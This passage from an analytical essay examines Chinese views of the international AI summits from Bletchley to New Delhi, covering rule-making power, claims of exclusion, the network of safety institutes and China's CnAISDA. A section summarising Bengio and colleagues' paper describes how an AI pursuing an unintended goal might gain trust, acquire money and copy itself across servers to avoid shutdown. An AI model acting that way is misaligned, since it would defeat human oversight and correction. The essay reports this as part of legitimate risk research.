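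Convening the first summit may have given Britain the power to define the problem, but Britain lost it within fifteen months. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity, and the Paris summit was mostly about other things. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that many Chinese attendees felt the tone had moved from safety to development and innovation.

Countries behind in AI have also used the summits to promote their own norms. Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang, writing in the Fudan journal Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), argue that latecomers adopt the parts of other people's norms they like, adapt other parts to local needs and sometimes create their own. African governments, for example, welcomed what UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics said about capacity-building and technology transfer, but were wary of clauses that might restrict data flows. Cai and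 Guan's example of a latecomer creating its own norms is "MANAV", a set of principles India launched at the New Delhi summit, which they see as an alternative to the American, European and Chinese frameworks.

The West also had no single definition to impose. Huanqiu pointed out during Bletchley that Britain and the United States had different priorities for regulation. Neither country later signed the Paris statement.

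A Fudan team led by Jiang Tianjiao nevertheless grouped Bletchley, Seoul and Paris together as meetings through which developed countries promoted an agenda that suited them (Jiang 2026, *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作*, "AI cooperation in the enlarged BRICS from the perspective of the Global South"). But the Bletchley and Paris agendas had little in common. If both count as Western, it is hard to see what agenda a developed country could set that would not. Jiang could reply that who chooses the topic matters more than what it is. That position is coherent, but it abandons the second step of the argument, which depends on frontier risk in particular.

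### Whom does a focus on frontier risk favour?

The case for the second step starts from Gui's observation that a few companies control the large computing clusters, the best research groups and the data, and that governments have to rely on them for information about the risks. In 2023 most of the companies with frontier models were American. A meeting about such models naturally includes their makers, while a country that mainly wants affordable computing power has little to contribute and may not get to raise its own concerns.

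Frontier rules, though, first burden the developers who build frontier models. A developer in Ethiopia who adapts a small open model for farmers would have no model that needs testing for whether it can help design a pathogen. If the rules applied only to the most capable systems, they would slow the leading developers and might help others catch up.

Feng Shuai and two colleagues, in the same issue of the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making, nearly reverse the second step. They sort governments by what they mainly want from AI governance. The United States wants power, while the EU, Britain and India put safety first and China, Japan and Russia put development first. They argue that the governments keenest on regulation are those that cannot lead in technology and so use regulation to gain discourse power. Britain, for example, had a fairly permissive policy in 2022 and changed course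 under Sunak. Feng and colleagues doubt that the strategy can work for long. They cite an estimate that the EU's AI Act could raise costs for European AI companies by up to 17%, and they expect influence won through rules to fade if there is no technology behind it.

This fits Shen's view of Britain much better than Liang Xiao's view of the leaders, because safety rules become a tool that the runner-up uses against the front-runner. The classification also groups India with Europe and Japan with China, so it does not separate Western countries from the others.

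China's position further complicates the second step, because China is not an ordinary late developer. Jiang cites Stanford figures that give it 61.1% of the world's AI patents in 2022, against 20.9% for the United States. Patents are a crude measure, but Chinese companies also make the kind of safety commitments that frontier developers make. Zhipu AI was one of the 16 companies that signed a safety pledge at Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely mirror the Seoul ones, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

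The December commitments can support either side. A Chinese industry alliance issued its own version of the Seoul text and companies signed it voluntarily, which suggests that the text did not shut Chinese companies out. But the template came from a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted, and getting others to copy your template is a large part of discourse power. The commitments are better evidence that the summit influenced Chinese companies than that it harmed them.

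Liang Xiao treats China as a representative of developing countries, but their interests may differ on rules for frontier developers. If such rules favour frontier developers, they favour DeepSeek and Alibaba over most companies in Brazil or South Africa. Jiang reports that India is wary of the discourse power of technologically strong countries in both the East and the West.

### From safety standards to barriers

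The third step was speculative in 2023, when there were hardly any agreed tests or standards for frontier models. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the mostly governmental bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China was not among them, and two academics, Li Xuan and Li Xing, discussed its absence in a China Daily commentary on 5 November 2024.

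Li and Li (2024), in *Can't leave China out of AI*, wrote that the network was meant to align research, testing and standards so that developers could comply more easily across its members. They linked this to domestic work in the United States, where more than 280 organisations had joined a government consortium on AI safety and federal agencies had published over 100 guidance documents and policy initiatives. They thought this work matched American ambitions to govern AI globally, and saw the competition over AI safety rules as part of a wider contest between "a status quo power and a rising power".

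Li and Li say that China stayed away to "distance itself" from rule-making centred on the West, but conclude that it "must not be excluded". Both could be true if China wanted to join on better terms, but Li and Li do not show whether anyone had invited China or turned it away. They also write with approval that China is becoming a rule-maker itself, so their complaint is mostly about China's share in writing the rules. Others share that concern. Shen suggested in 2023 that China might host a more influential conference of its own, and Jiang recommends encouraging BRICS partners to use Chinese specifications for connecting medical devices.

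*人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) ("Preview of the meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes"), which Tsinghua's CISS published just before the network first met that same month, describes in more detail how a barrier might arise. In it, Gao Longxu expected the G7 countries to build on Bletchley and Seoul with common standards, joint laboratories and shared information. They might sort models by risk and attach testing and transparency duties to each level. Members of a "core circle" would then exchange technology easily, while outsiders went through stricter checks. Gao called the result a "technical barrier" (技术屏障) and thought other countries might have to choose between following the alliance's rules and developing AI in their own way.

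But in the same brief, Gao predicted that most declarations about AI safety would be unenforceable and would serve mainly as political publicity. Governments would hold more and more summits with less and less effect, which Gao called "governance involution" (治理内卷), after a popular Chinese term for ever harder competition that gets nobody anywhere. A declaration that has no effect cannot keep anyone out of a market, so the two predictions are compatible only if the leaders' declarations do little while the institutes' technical work has consequences. That is plausible, and it would mean that China has reason to fear the institutes' work rather than the declarations it signed.

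By July 2026, Jiang's team was writing of a "rule monopoly" (规则垄断) held by developed countries. In Jiang's account, a group of these countries agrees on strict rules within a "regulatory circle", presents them as an international consensus, and then uses alliances and political influence to make others accept them. The team's main example is the EU, whose market is so attractive that multinational companies apply its rules worldwide. The report also cites an Atlantic Council finding that the United States holds at least half the votes in 11 of 39 international standards organisations. But elsewhere the team says that the monopoly *may* form, and that there are still no unified, universal rules for AI.

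Zhu and Su were worried specifically about rules without legal force. A regulator can copy a voluntary standard into law, and a large customer can write it into a contract. The objection that the summit declarations do not bind anyone is therefore weaker than it looks. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) said a week before Bletchley that the meeting would not produce a new international regulatory framework.

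A remark by Liang Huaixin, a scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, suggests another way soft rules could become binding in practice. Soon after Bletchley, Liang told Huanqiu that global rules needed to deal with platforms that Western countries controlled or had "captured". The remark was one item in a list, and "platforms" could mean AI services or international forums. If Liang meant AI services, a company that rents out chips or models could require its customers to follow a summit standard, and customers with no other supplier would have to agree.

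Jiang describes a case of this kind of pressure, though it involved no summit text. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest 1.5 billion dollars in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The American government used its control over access to chips and computing power to make G42 remove equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. A Microsoft executive later said that switching back would become harder and harder.

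China's signatures are a better objection, since its diplomats presumably saw no serious trap in the three documents they endorsed. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist who took part in Bletchley, told Huanqiu that the meeting had not been only for the West, although he thought the United Nations was the most suitable place for global governance. In February 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), which Zeng co-wrote with Xue Lan, Lu Chuanying and others, called the series "a distinct forum for international collaboration". Lu had helped to plan the journal issue in which Gui and Feng criticised the competition over rules, so he evidently did not think that such criticism ruled out working through the summits.

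Shen's doubts about Britain are harder to classify. A host that could not lead could hardly impose its rules on China. But Shen thought the United States would resist British leadership, which suggests that it might write the rules instead. It did write some outside the summits, such as the export controls on chips.

### What would show that a barrier exists

The third step is a claim about trade and access to technology, so evidence could settle it. Any of these would count in its favour:

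- A law, government purchasing rule or export licence makes access to a market or technology depend on a summit commitment, or on a test by one of the networked institutes.
- Members of the network accept one another's test results but refuse equivalent results from laboratories in China or other countries outside it.
- An international standards body adopts tests that the network drafted, and regulators then make them compulsory. This would be especially hard to fight, because World Trade Organization rules presume that regulations based on international standards are not unnecessary obstacles to trade.
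- A developer loses a sale, or pays for a long delay, and can trace the loss to one of these measures.

The argument also depends on the summits having made a difference. US chip controls and European AI rules can be real barriers for Chinese companies, but the summits did not create them. The United States introduced its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a year before Bletchley, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The binding AI treaty that Li and Li mention, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, came from the Council of Europe, not the summits.

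Liang Xiao, Gao and Jiang's team do not name any product or company that a summit text has kept out of a market. This omission is a minor weakness for Liang Xiao and Gao, who were writing early and about the future. It is more serious for Jiang's team, who published after all four summits and still took their examples of pressure from European law, American export policy and the Microsoft deal. Some barriers would be hard to detect, such as when a company never tries to enter a market because it expects to fail the tests. The fear that safety standards could become barriers is reasonable, but so far there is no good evidence that the summits' own texts have become barriers.

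## The summits as an exclusive club

The complaint about rules does not depend on who was invited. Liang Xiao and Gao Longxu would have had the same worries if Britain had given China a seat in every session at Bletchley and the resulting tests had still favoured the companies already ahead. The complaint about membership is that a few governments settle matters among themselves and then present the result to everyone else, which is objectionable even if the result is fair. Shen Yi made both complaints in one interview. The complaint about membership should be easier to check, because it depends on who was in the room, but even that was disputed in the case of Bletchley.

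### The second day at Bletchley

Britain reserved part of 2 November 2023 for what it called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives" of governments, Reuters reported. The day before, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". He also said that China's presence at the summit mattered because it was a "major AI power".

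Zhao Chen had heard about the plan before the summit opened. He told Kankan News that the first day was about the risks and the second about what to do, with the G7 at the core of a group of more than 20 countries. The G7 had just agreed a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and Zhao expected the group to carry that work forward. He asked whether the group would look for methods the whole world could use, or whether an "ally circle" (盟友圈) would write a "code of conduct" to suit its own interests and values. He did not answer the question, but said the group needed close watching.

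Zhao divided the two days too sharply, because the British government's programme for the first day, which China attended, included discussions of what national policymakers and the international community should do about frontier AI. He also overestimated the size of the second group, which had ten countries and the EU. But he was right that this smaller group would go further. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all the countries present backed a scientific report on frontier AI, while only "a number of countries" agreed with the companies on state-led testing of new models before release.

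Shen was less patient, accusing the G7 of "holding a side meeting" (开小会) with its allies. He called this the usual routine of a dominant power gathering a "small circle" of core allies. Qin An, deputy director of an expert committee on counter-terrorism and cyber security at the China Society of Police Law, similarly said on the summit's second day that the so-called like-minded countries were following an American strategy of forming a "small circle" of core allies against China. His remark comes near the end of Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), which is otherwise fairly positive about the summit. Earlier in the article, the legal scholar Li Zonghui predicts that people looking for the origin of AI governance will think first of the Bletchley Declaration.

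Shen and Qin used almost the same words, so both were probably repeating a stock phrase. Neither gave evidence that Washington had chosen the guests. According to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China to Bletchley. The former prime minister Liz Truss had also asked Sunak to reconsider the invitation. If Britain had simply been following American strategy, it would presumably have listened to the American officials.

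The list of participants supports the two men's case better than their rhetoric does. It contains all seven members of the G7, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Apart from Singapore, every country on it is either the United States or one of its treaty allies. The meeting was about testing frontier models, but the list does not fit a rule of inviting only countries that build them. The ten companies that the UK Government named as participants came from the United States, Britain and France, so the other seven countries had none. China had neither a minister nor a company on the list, although the brokerage CLSA put China's share of the world's large language models at 40%.

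A better defence is that the planned tests covered national security, and governments rarely share the methods or results of weapon-related tests with a rival. This is reasonable, but accepting it means admitting that Britain chose the group partly on political trust, as Zhao suspected.

Still, "against China" goes too far, because Britain also left out 17 other countries that had endorsed the declaration, among them India, Brazil, the Netherlands and Ukraine. The planned guest list was also not limited to allied governments. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed the United Nations among those expected at Sunak's first session, though the UN does not appear in the chair's statement on testing.

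### Was Wu Zhaohui there?

The day after the summit, China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on Thursday, the final day. His attendance had not been reported before. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and Britain had not listed China among the participants. When Reuters asked why he had missed the public events, the ministry referred it to the British organisers. A British spokesperson would not comment on the attendance of individual countries. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly, but said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

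Both governments may have been telling the truth, because the programme for 2 November had two strands. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, and "in parallel" Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, would bring her international counterparts back together to agree next steps. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the day's roundtables, says that Donelan's group discussed the scientific report and that countries were asked to nominate experts to its advisory panel. China backed the report, so it would have made sense for Wu to be there. CSIS also hints at this, saying that the Seoul summit followed the same invitation list as Bletchley, "including inviting China to only the ministerial meeting".

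So Wu most likely sat with Donelan, not Sunak. But this is an inference, and no published account seems to settle it. Reuters treated the day as a single meeting that Sunak chaired.

If Wu was in Donelan's meeting, China was shut out of the session that produced the testing plan, not of the whole second day, as many people assumed at the time. That complaint is narrower than Qin's but stronger, because that session had the most practical consequences of any part of the summit. Shen's phrase about a side meeting would then be quite accurate.

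If Wu did attend Sunak's session, the complaint about membership mostly fails. China would have heard the discussion and either declined to join the testing plan or never been invited to join. It could still complain about status, since Britain would have let a Chinese minister in and then kept him out of the photograph. Diplomats do care about such things, but his absence from a photograph is weak evidence that China had no say.

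In either case, the ministry's account conflicts with the commentators' view that Britain had snubbed China. The ministry could have agreed with them, but it made a point of saying that its minister had been there on the second day. Shen and Qin spoke before the ministry did, so they were not knowingly contradicting it. A ministry also has reasons to avoid looking snubbed, just as Sunak, under attack at home for inviting China, had reasons not to advertise Wu's presence. But anyone who now cites the second day as proof that China was excluded has to explain why the Chinese government said otherwise.

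### Seoul

The group from Sunak's 2023 session became a regular one when it met again six months later. The ten countries and the EU that adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul on 21 May 2024 were the same ones on the Bletchley list. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), in which they agreed to link their AI safety institutes, refers back to the testing session at Bletchley.

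China Daily did not revive the "small circle" charge, although this was the obvious moment for Chinese media to do so. In a report on the first day, Yang listed the signatories, described the planned network of institutes and noted that one of the companies making safety commitments was Chinese, but did not mention that China itself was missing. The next day, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024) came closer to criticism, reporting doubts about the event because fewer countries took part than at Bletchley and the chief executives of Tesla and OpenAI stayed away.

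The second report quoted a computer scientist in South Korea, Yang Yoon-seok, who wanted AI to be shared fairly "rather than being subordinated to a few organizations and companies". His concern was about who owns the technology and had little to do with who was invited. A business group in Hong Kong welcomed the companies' promises as an interim solution until governments agreed on rules. China Daily could easily have criticized the guest list but didn't, though Chinese-language coverage may have been harsher.

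The complaint is a poor fit for the ministers' meeting on the second day at Seoul. The UK government listed 20 governments as participants in the summit, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley, so the China Daily report was right that numbers had fallen. But 27 countries adopted the ministers' statement. They included every government on the participants list except China, plus eight countries that were not on the list, among them Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. The hosts had kept China out of the leaders' session, but its absence from the ministers' statement looks more like its own decision. China attended the ministers' meeting, and Britain and South Korea are very unlikely to have refused its signature when they were collecting signatures from countries that had not come.

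### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the strongest evidence for the complaint about exclusivity. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the European Commission. Elmgren and Guest, who study China and international AI governance, wrote that week that the organisers had not invited China.

Failure to meet the entry conditions does not fully explain China's exclusion. China had no official national institute to invite, only local bodies in Beijing and Shanghai that were competing for promotion to the national level. But the organisers invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institute either. Kenya had also not signed the statement of intent at Seoul, so signing was not a requirement.

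Elmgren and Guest describe a circular problem. The Chinese government would look foolish if it founded an institute on a British and American model and then wasn't invited, so doubt about being invited gave it a reason not to found one. Without an institute, China was easier to leave out. In July 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China to set up an institute so that it could take part, which suggests that at least some prominent Chinese scientists wanted to join the club more than they wanted to denounce it.

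American politics made it doubtful that China would be welcome. In a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer said the Chinese Communist Party must not be allowed to "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. His speech did not set the network's policy, but a Chinese reader could reasonably have taken it as a statement of the meeting's purpose. Some individual Chinese experts did attend parts of the meeting, however, according to *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. DigiChina thought the full story of China's absence was still unclear.

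In a preview for Tsinghua's CISS, Gao predicted that the meeting would speed up "bloc-isation" (阵营化), the splitting of AI governance into a Western-led technology alliance and everyone else. The forecast, with its core circle and "outer circle" (外围圈层), restates the "small circle" complaint in academic language and in more detail than Shen or Qin. Oddly, Gao never mentions that China was missing from the network or asks whether anyone had invited it. The preview refers only to "non-Western countries" and countries outside the alliance.

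Li Xuan and Li Xing had raised China's absence in China Daily only weeks earlier, so the subject was not forbidden. Perhaps Gao thought the point too obvious to make. The CISS text was part of a series of short research updates, mostly based on Western think-tank reports, and comment on Chinese policy may not have suited the format. Or the centre may have been careful because the government had not yet decided what kind of body to set up. When China presented a counterpart to the institutes three months later, Tsinghua was its main contact point. There is little evidence for any of these explanations.

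Gao also saw some benefits in the network. In the preview, Gao expected shared testing standards to reduce duplicated work and lower costs for companies that operate in several countries. Gao also suggested common rules for the most dangerous uses of AI and local rules for the rest. Gao therefore thought the network could improve coordination among its members while deepening their split with non-members.

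Gao had thought the meeting might discuss agreements with some binding force, but it produced less than that. The mission statement from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists plans for research, testing, guidance and inclusion, with most of the sharing to be done "as appropriate". Under inclusion, the members said they would engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". That description covers China, but the statement doesn't commit the members to admitting anyone.

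In December 2025, the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) still listed the same nine countries and the EU as members more than a year after China had presented its own counterpart body. China may never have applied, but the lack of such a body no longer explains its absence.

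### A seat for China, or seats for everyone?

Zeng Yi, the Bletchley participant who denied that the meeting had been only for the West, made a milder complaint, telling Huanqiu that it was too small. He said the result would be more complete if 40 or more countries were invited the next year, and that truly inclusive cooperation required the courage to listen to more voices that differed from one's own. He had already said this at the summit when he summed up a roundtable discussion.

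Zeng wants a different remedy from the one Zhao and Shen want. Zhao said that a global summit without China would not deserve the word "global", because China's industry and technology were among the world's best. Shen called leaving China out laughable for similar reasons. Their argument that China is too important to exclude has considerable merit. On the day the testing network opened its meeting in San Francisco, China's DeepSeek announced a model that TIME described as probably the first to rival OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Without a formal link to China, the network will miss some of the systems it most needs to understand.

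But the argument from importance gives countries like Bangladesh or Bolivia no claim to an invitation. A closed meeting of the United States, China, Britain and a few others would satisfy it and still be a club. Elmgren and Guest noted that although China had called for the UN to lead, it had so far shown "a clear preference" for a seat at small Western-led gatherings. Chinese commentators often combine the two arguments by presenting China as the voice of the developing world, as Li Zonghui did in Global Times. That works only if other developing countries agree to let China represent them, and they might prefer to attend themselves.

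### Paris and New Delhi

By Zeng's standard, the summits failed in Seoul and then passed easily.

| Gathering | Size | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, full summit, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Took part and signed |
| Bletchley, session on testing | 10 countries and the EU | Not listed |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Not invited |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU adopted the statement | Took part but did not adopt it |
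| Network of institutes, 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | Not invited, though some experts attended |
| Paris, 2025 | Participants from over 100 countries | Took part and signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Participants from over 100 countries | Took part and signed |

The figures for Paris and New Delhi include company staff, researchers and campaigners, so they do not mean that 100 governments negotiated the texts. Counting signatures is stricter, and the summits still meet Zeng's test by that measure. Fifty-eight states signed the Paris statement, though the United States and Britain, the two countries at the centre of the supposed circle, did not. The New Delhi declaration initially had 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

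Chinese state media noticed the change. CGTN (2026) described the New Delhi summit as "a platform for the Global South to assert its technological sovereignty", nearly the opposite of what Qin had said about Bletchley. After 2025, the series could still be called a club only if a small group wrote the texts before the other participants arrived, as can happen in diplomacy, but China at least was not excluded from the drafting at New Delhi. A Tsinghua scholar sat in one of the working groups there and made recommendations on the final documents.

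Even at a widely attended summit, some countries may have little presence. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that one participant in New Delhi said Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. This was a scheduling conflict rather than an exclusion, but fewer Chinese scientists and companies took part in the conversations around the declaration than China's name on it suggests.

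The complaint therefore no longer fits the summits very well, but it does fit some of the groups that have formed around them. The network of institutes grew out of a leaders' session at Seoul and has outlasted the summits' focus on safety. While hosting China at the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supply chains that Fortune described as an effort to counter Chinese AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel already belonged. Because Pax Silica deals with chips and factories, it may well matter more to Chinese companies than anything in the summit's declaration.

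## The summits as a chance to cooperate on the gravest risks

Britain called the Bletchley summit because its government feared what the most capable AI models might do. Several prominent Chinese scientists and policy scholars share this fear, and complaints about who writes the rules and who gets to take part do not refute it. These scientists and scholars value the summits mainly because Chinese and Western experts can use them to work together on the same dangers.

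### Two joint texts in October 2023

From 18 to 20 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, more than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park near Oxford for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened it with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, according to Tsinghua AIR, the research institute that Zhang headed. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the resulting statement, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, released the full text in English and Chinese the day before the summit, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

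The signatories wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", through misuse or because future systems escape human control. Their main proposals were:

- Governments should make developers register every model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies, and should monitor large data centres.
- Independent auditors should check frontier developers' models and information security.
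- Governments should define red lines. If a system crosses one, its operators must shut down every copy at once. Developers of the most advanced models must satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that this will not happen.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

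The demands are a little milder than press accounts suggested, since the signatories asked for an "international coordination process" and did not mention an international regulator. The Chinese version is firmer than the English in one place, stating that AI *will* pose (将构成) an existential risk where the English has "may". Loose translation probably explains the difference, but the signatories evidently did not soften the warning for Chinese readers.

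*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared the same month, explained how people might lose control of AI. Its co-authors included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law. The journal Science published a revised version on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit began.

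Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that only roughly matches what they want, and their data never covers every situation, so the system may end up pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If it were capable enough, it could win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself onto servers around the world to avoid being switched off. People might also give up control voluntarily. Companies that pay staff to check their AI's decisions could lose business to companies that don't, until hardly any still check.

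In the Science version, Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that take effect automatically when models reach certain capabilities and relax if progress is slow. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on such rules. Bengio and colleagues also said that, until regulators catch up, companies should make "if-then" commitments to take specified safety measures if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

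Wu Zhaohui's sentence at Bletchley about human control was much less substantial than this argument. His ministry could easily have known the fuller argument, because Xue and Gao both sat on its expert committee for AI governance, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* noted. Concordia AI also pointed out that China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, though not to address frontier risks. Regulators could have adopted some of the scientists' ideas by changing what they checked for in those procedures.

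### Li Zonghui on the Bletchley Declaration

Li Zonghui, a legal scholar at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, praised the summit's declaration more highly than any of the scientists did. The day after China signed it, he told Global Times that the future model for dealing with AI risks had "officially been formed". He expected later generations to trace AI governance back to it.

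Li's reasons differed from the scientists'. He valued China's participation because China could speak for the Global South and offer an alternative to European regulation, and he did not discuss catastrophe in the quoted remarks. He said the EU regulates in advance according to risk, while China lets companies sell AI products first and regulates when it needs to, which leaves more room for innovation. China's approach, as he described it, is hard to reconcile with the Ditchley proposals, which would require developers of frontier models to satisfy regulators before release. Support for the Bletchley Declaration as a founding document does not necessarily extend to the rules that its most worried supporters want to build on it.

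His prediction has proved only partly correct. Chinese advocates of cooperation still cite the declaration, but the later summits moved on to other subjects.

### Fu Ying in Paris

Fu Ying argued for cooperation on 10 February 2025, at a side event that the Tony Blair Institute hosted during the Paris summit. She spoke alongside Bengio and the American scholar Alondra Nelson on a panel about the science of AI safety. Tsinghua University's CISS, which Fu leads, published accounts of her remarks in Chinese and English.

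Fu said that people in China worry about AI on two levels, one of which is the risk of using it now in finance, city management, health care and research. She said the government had tried to balance innovation against risk in its rules, and that new companies had been founded to work on safety problems.

The other level is the risk from the technology's further development. Fu said that China paid close attention to the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that Chinese scientists largely agreed with their foreign colleagues on the subject. As evidence of China's engagement, she cited the Initiative, its signature on the Bletchley Declaration, and its UN resolution on capacity-building. The resolution is weak evidence because it is about access to AI rather than disasters. But in her own article about the session, *Cooperation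 for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu wrote that China was following discussions of the risks of "generative AI", a much less alarming subject than AGI. An editor may have misread the abbreviation.

She also said China had formed a network rather than a single safety institute because many ministries, research bodies and companies already worked on AI safety. A network, she said, would let all of them take part, share information and join in international work. Her explanation is probably true, but the government probably also did not want to choose between rival institutions.

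Fu called geopolitical interference a third level of concern. She recalled a 2019 discussion in Beijing at which Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked how the Chinese saw the dangers of AI. She told him that people could probably keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with everyone else, but that the machines were more likely to win if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other.

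On this argument, rivalry is itself a cause of the danger, so governments cannot wait for relations to improve before cooperating on safety. Fu thought the best hope was to combine America's lead in AI research with China's lead in applying it, though she admitted that few people expected this to happen.

Her appeal to rise above geopolitics was partly political. She blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for poisoning the atmosphere, and said nothing comparable about China's conduct. But she did not explicitly make cooperation on safety conditional on an end to chip controls, as Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration nearly had in November 2023. She did say the two countries should respect each other's "core interests", which would allow the Chinese government to set such a condition later.

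The panel's liveliest disagreement was about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio feared that criminals or terrorists would misuse them. Fu accepted that they carried risks, but argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws quickly and fits a Chinese belief that technology should benefit the public. She worried more about the secrecy of some large companies' models. Bengio conceded that problems are easier to spot in an open system.

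Both points can be true. Outside researchers can examine a published model more thoroughly, but its developer cannot recall it if they find a serious danger. The Ditchley statement, which Yao and Zhang signed, called for operators to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, and nobody can do that once thousands of people have downloaded it. On this question the statement is closer to Bengio's position than to Fu's. The question is also commercially awkward in China, where, as Fu wrote, most AI companies prefer open source.

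### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The network that Fu described is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders launched at another side event in Paris that week. DigiChina listed its eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
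- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is a think tank, and the China Center for Information Industry Development

The last of these is surprising because it had done little international work on AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggested in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it might provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. The network's name puts development before safety in Chinese but safety first in English.

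The three researchers traced the network's origins to Bletchley, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Some Chinese experts already worried about catastrophic risks, and they now had a model for their own organisation and foreign institutes that might want a Chinese partner. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea of an institute. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. In September, Zeng mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" on a slide during a talk at the United Nations, but nobody officially announced the network until months later.

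This is probably the best evidence that the summits changed something inside China. Chinese concern about AI predated Bletchley and might have produced a new body anyway. But the organisation's founders describe it as the equivalent of a British institute, and China launched it at a summit in France, so the idea probably did not arise independently.

The founders also presented a document in Paris that goes further than any Chinese envoy had at a summit. They proposed that the UN serve as the central platform for consultation, and that the world's safety institutes share what they know about common risks. They also proposed that governments and institutes together should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. In the English version, they ask for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version has only "early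 warning" (预警). The difference matters because a threshold has to be set in advance, and outsiders can then ask whether a model has passed it.

### Will the network test models?

CnAISDA's main job has been to represent China abroad. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own budget, staff or research teams, and its website was only in English. It did not seem to be set up to test frontier models itself, as the British and American institutes did. An official from China's planning commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed the network, according to AI Frontiers, though its exact relationship with the state was unclear.

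Several of its members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. In February 2026 Zeng and his colleagues published another framework for evaluating such risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

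Technical ability is therefore not the main obstacle. A testing body also needs access to models before release and a way to delay dangerous ones, and CnAISDA is not known to have either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, from mid-2026, concluded that China still had no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. It counted CnAISDA as one of many interested bodies, alongside several ministries and the army. It found that no single American institution was clearly responsible for model evaluation either.

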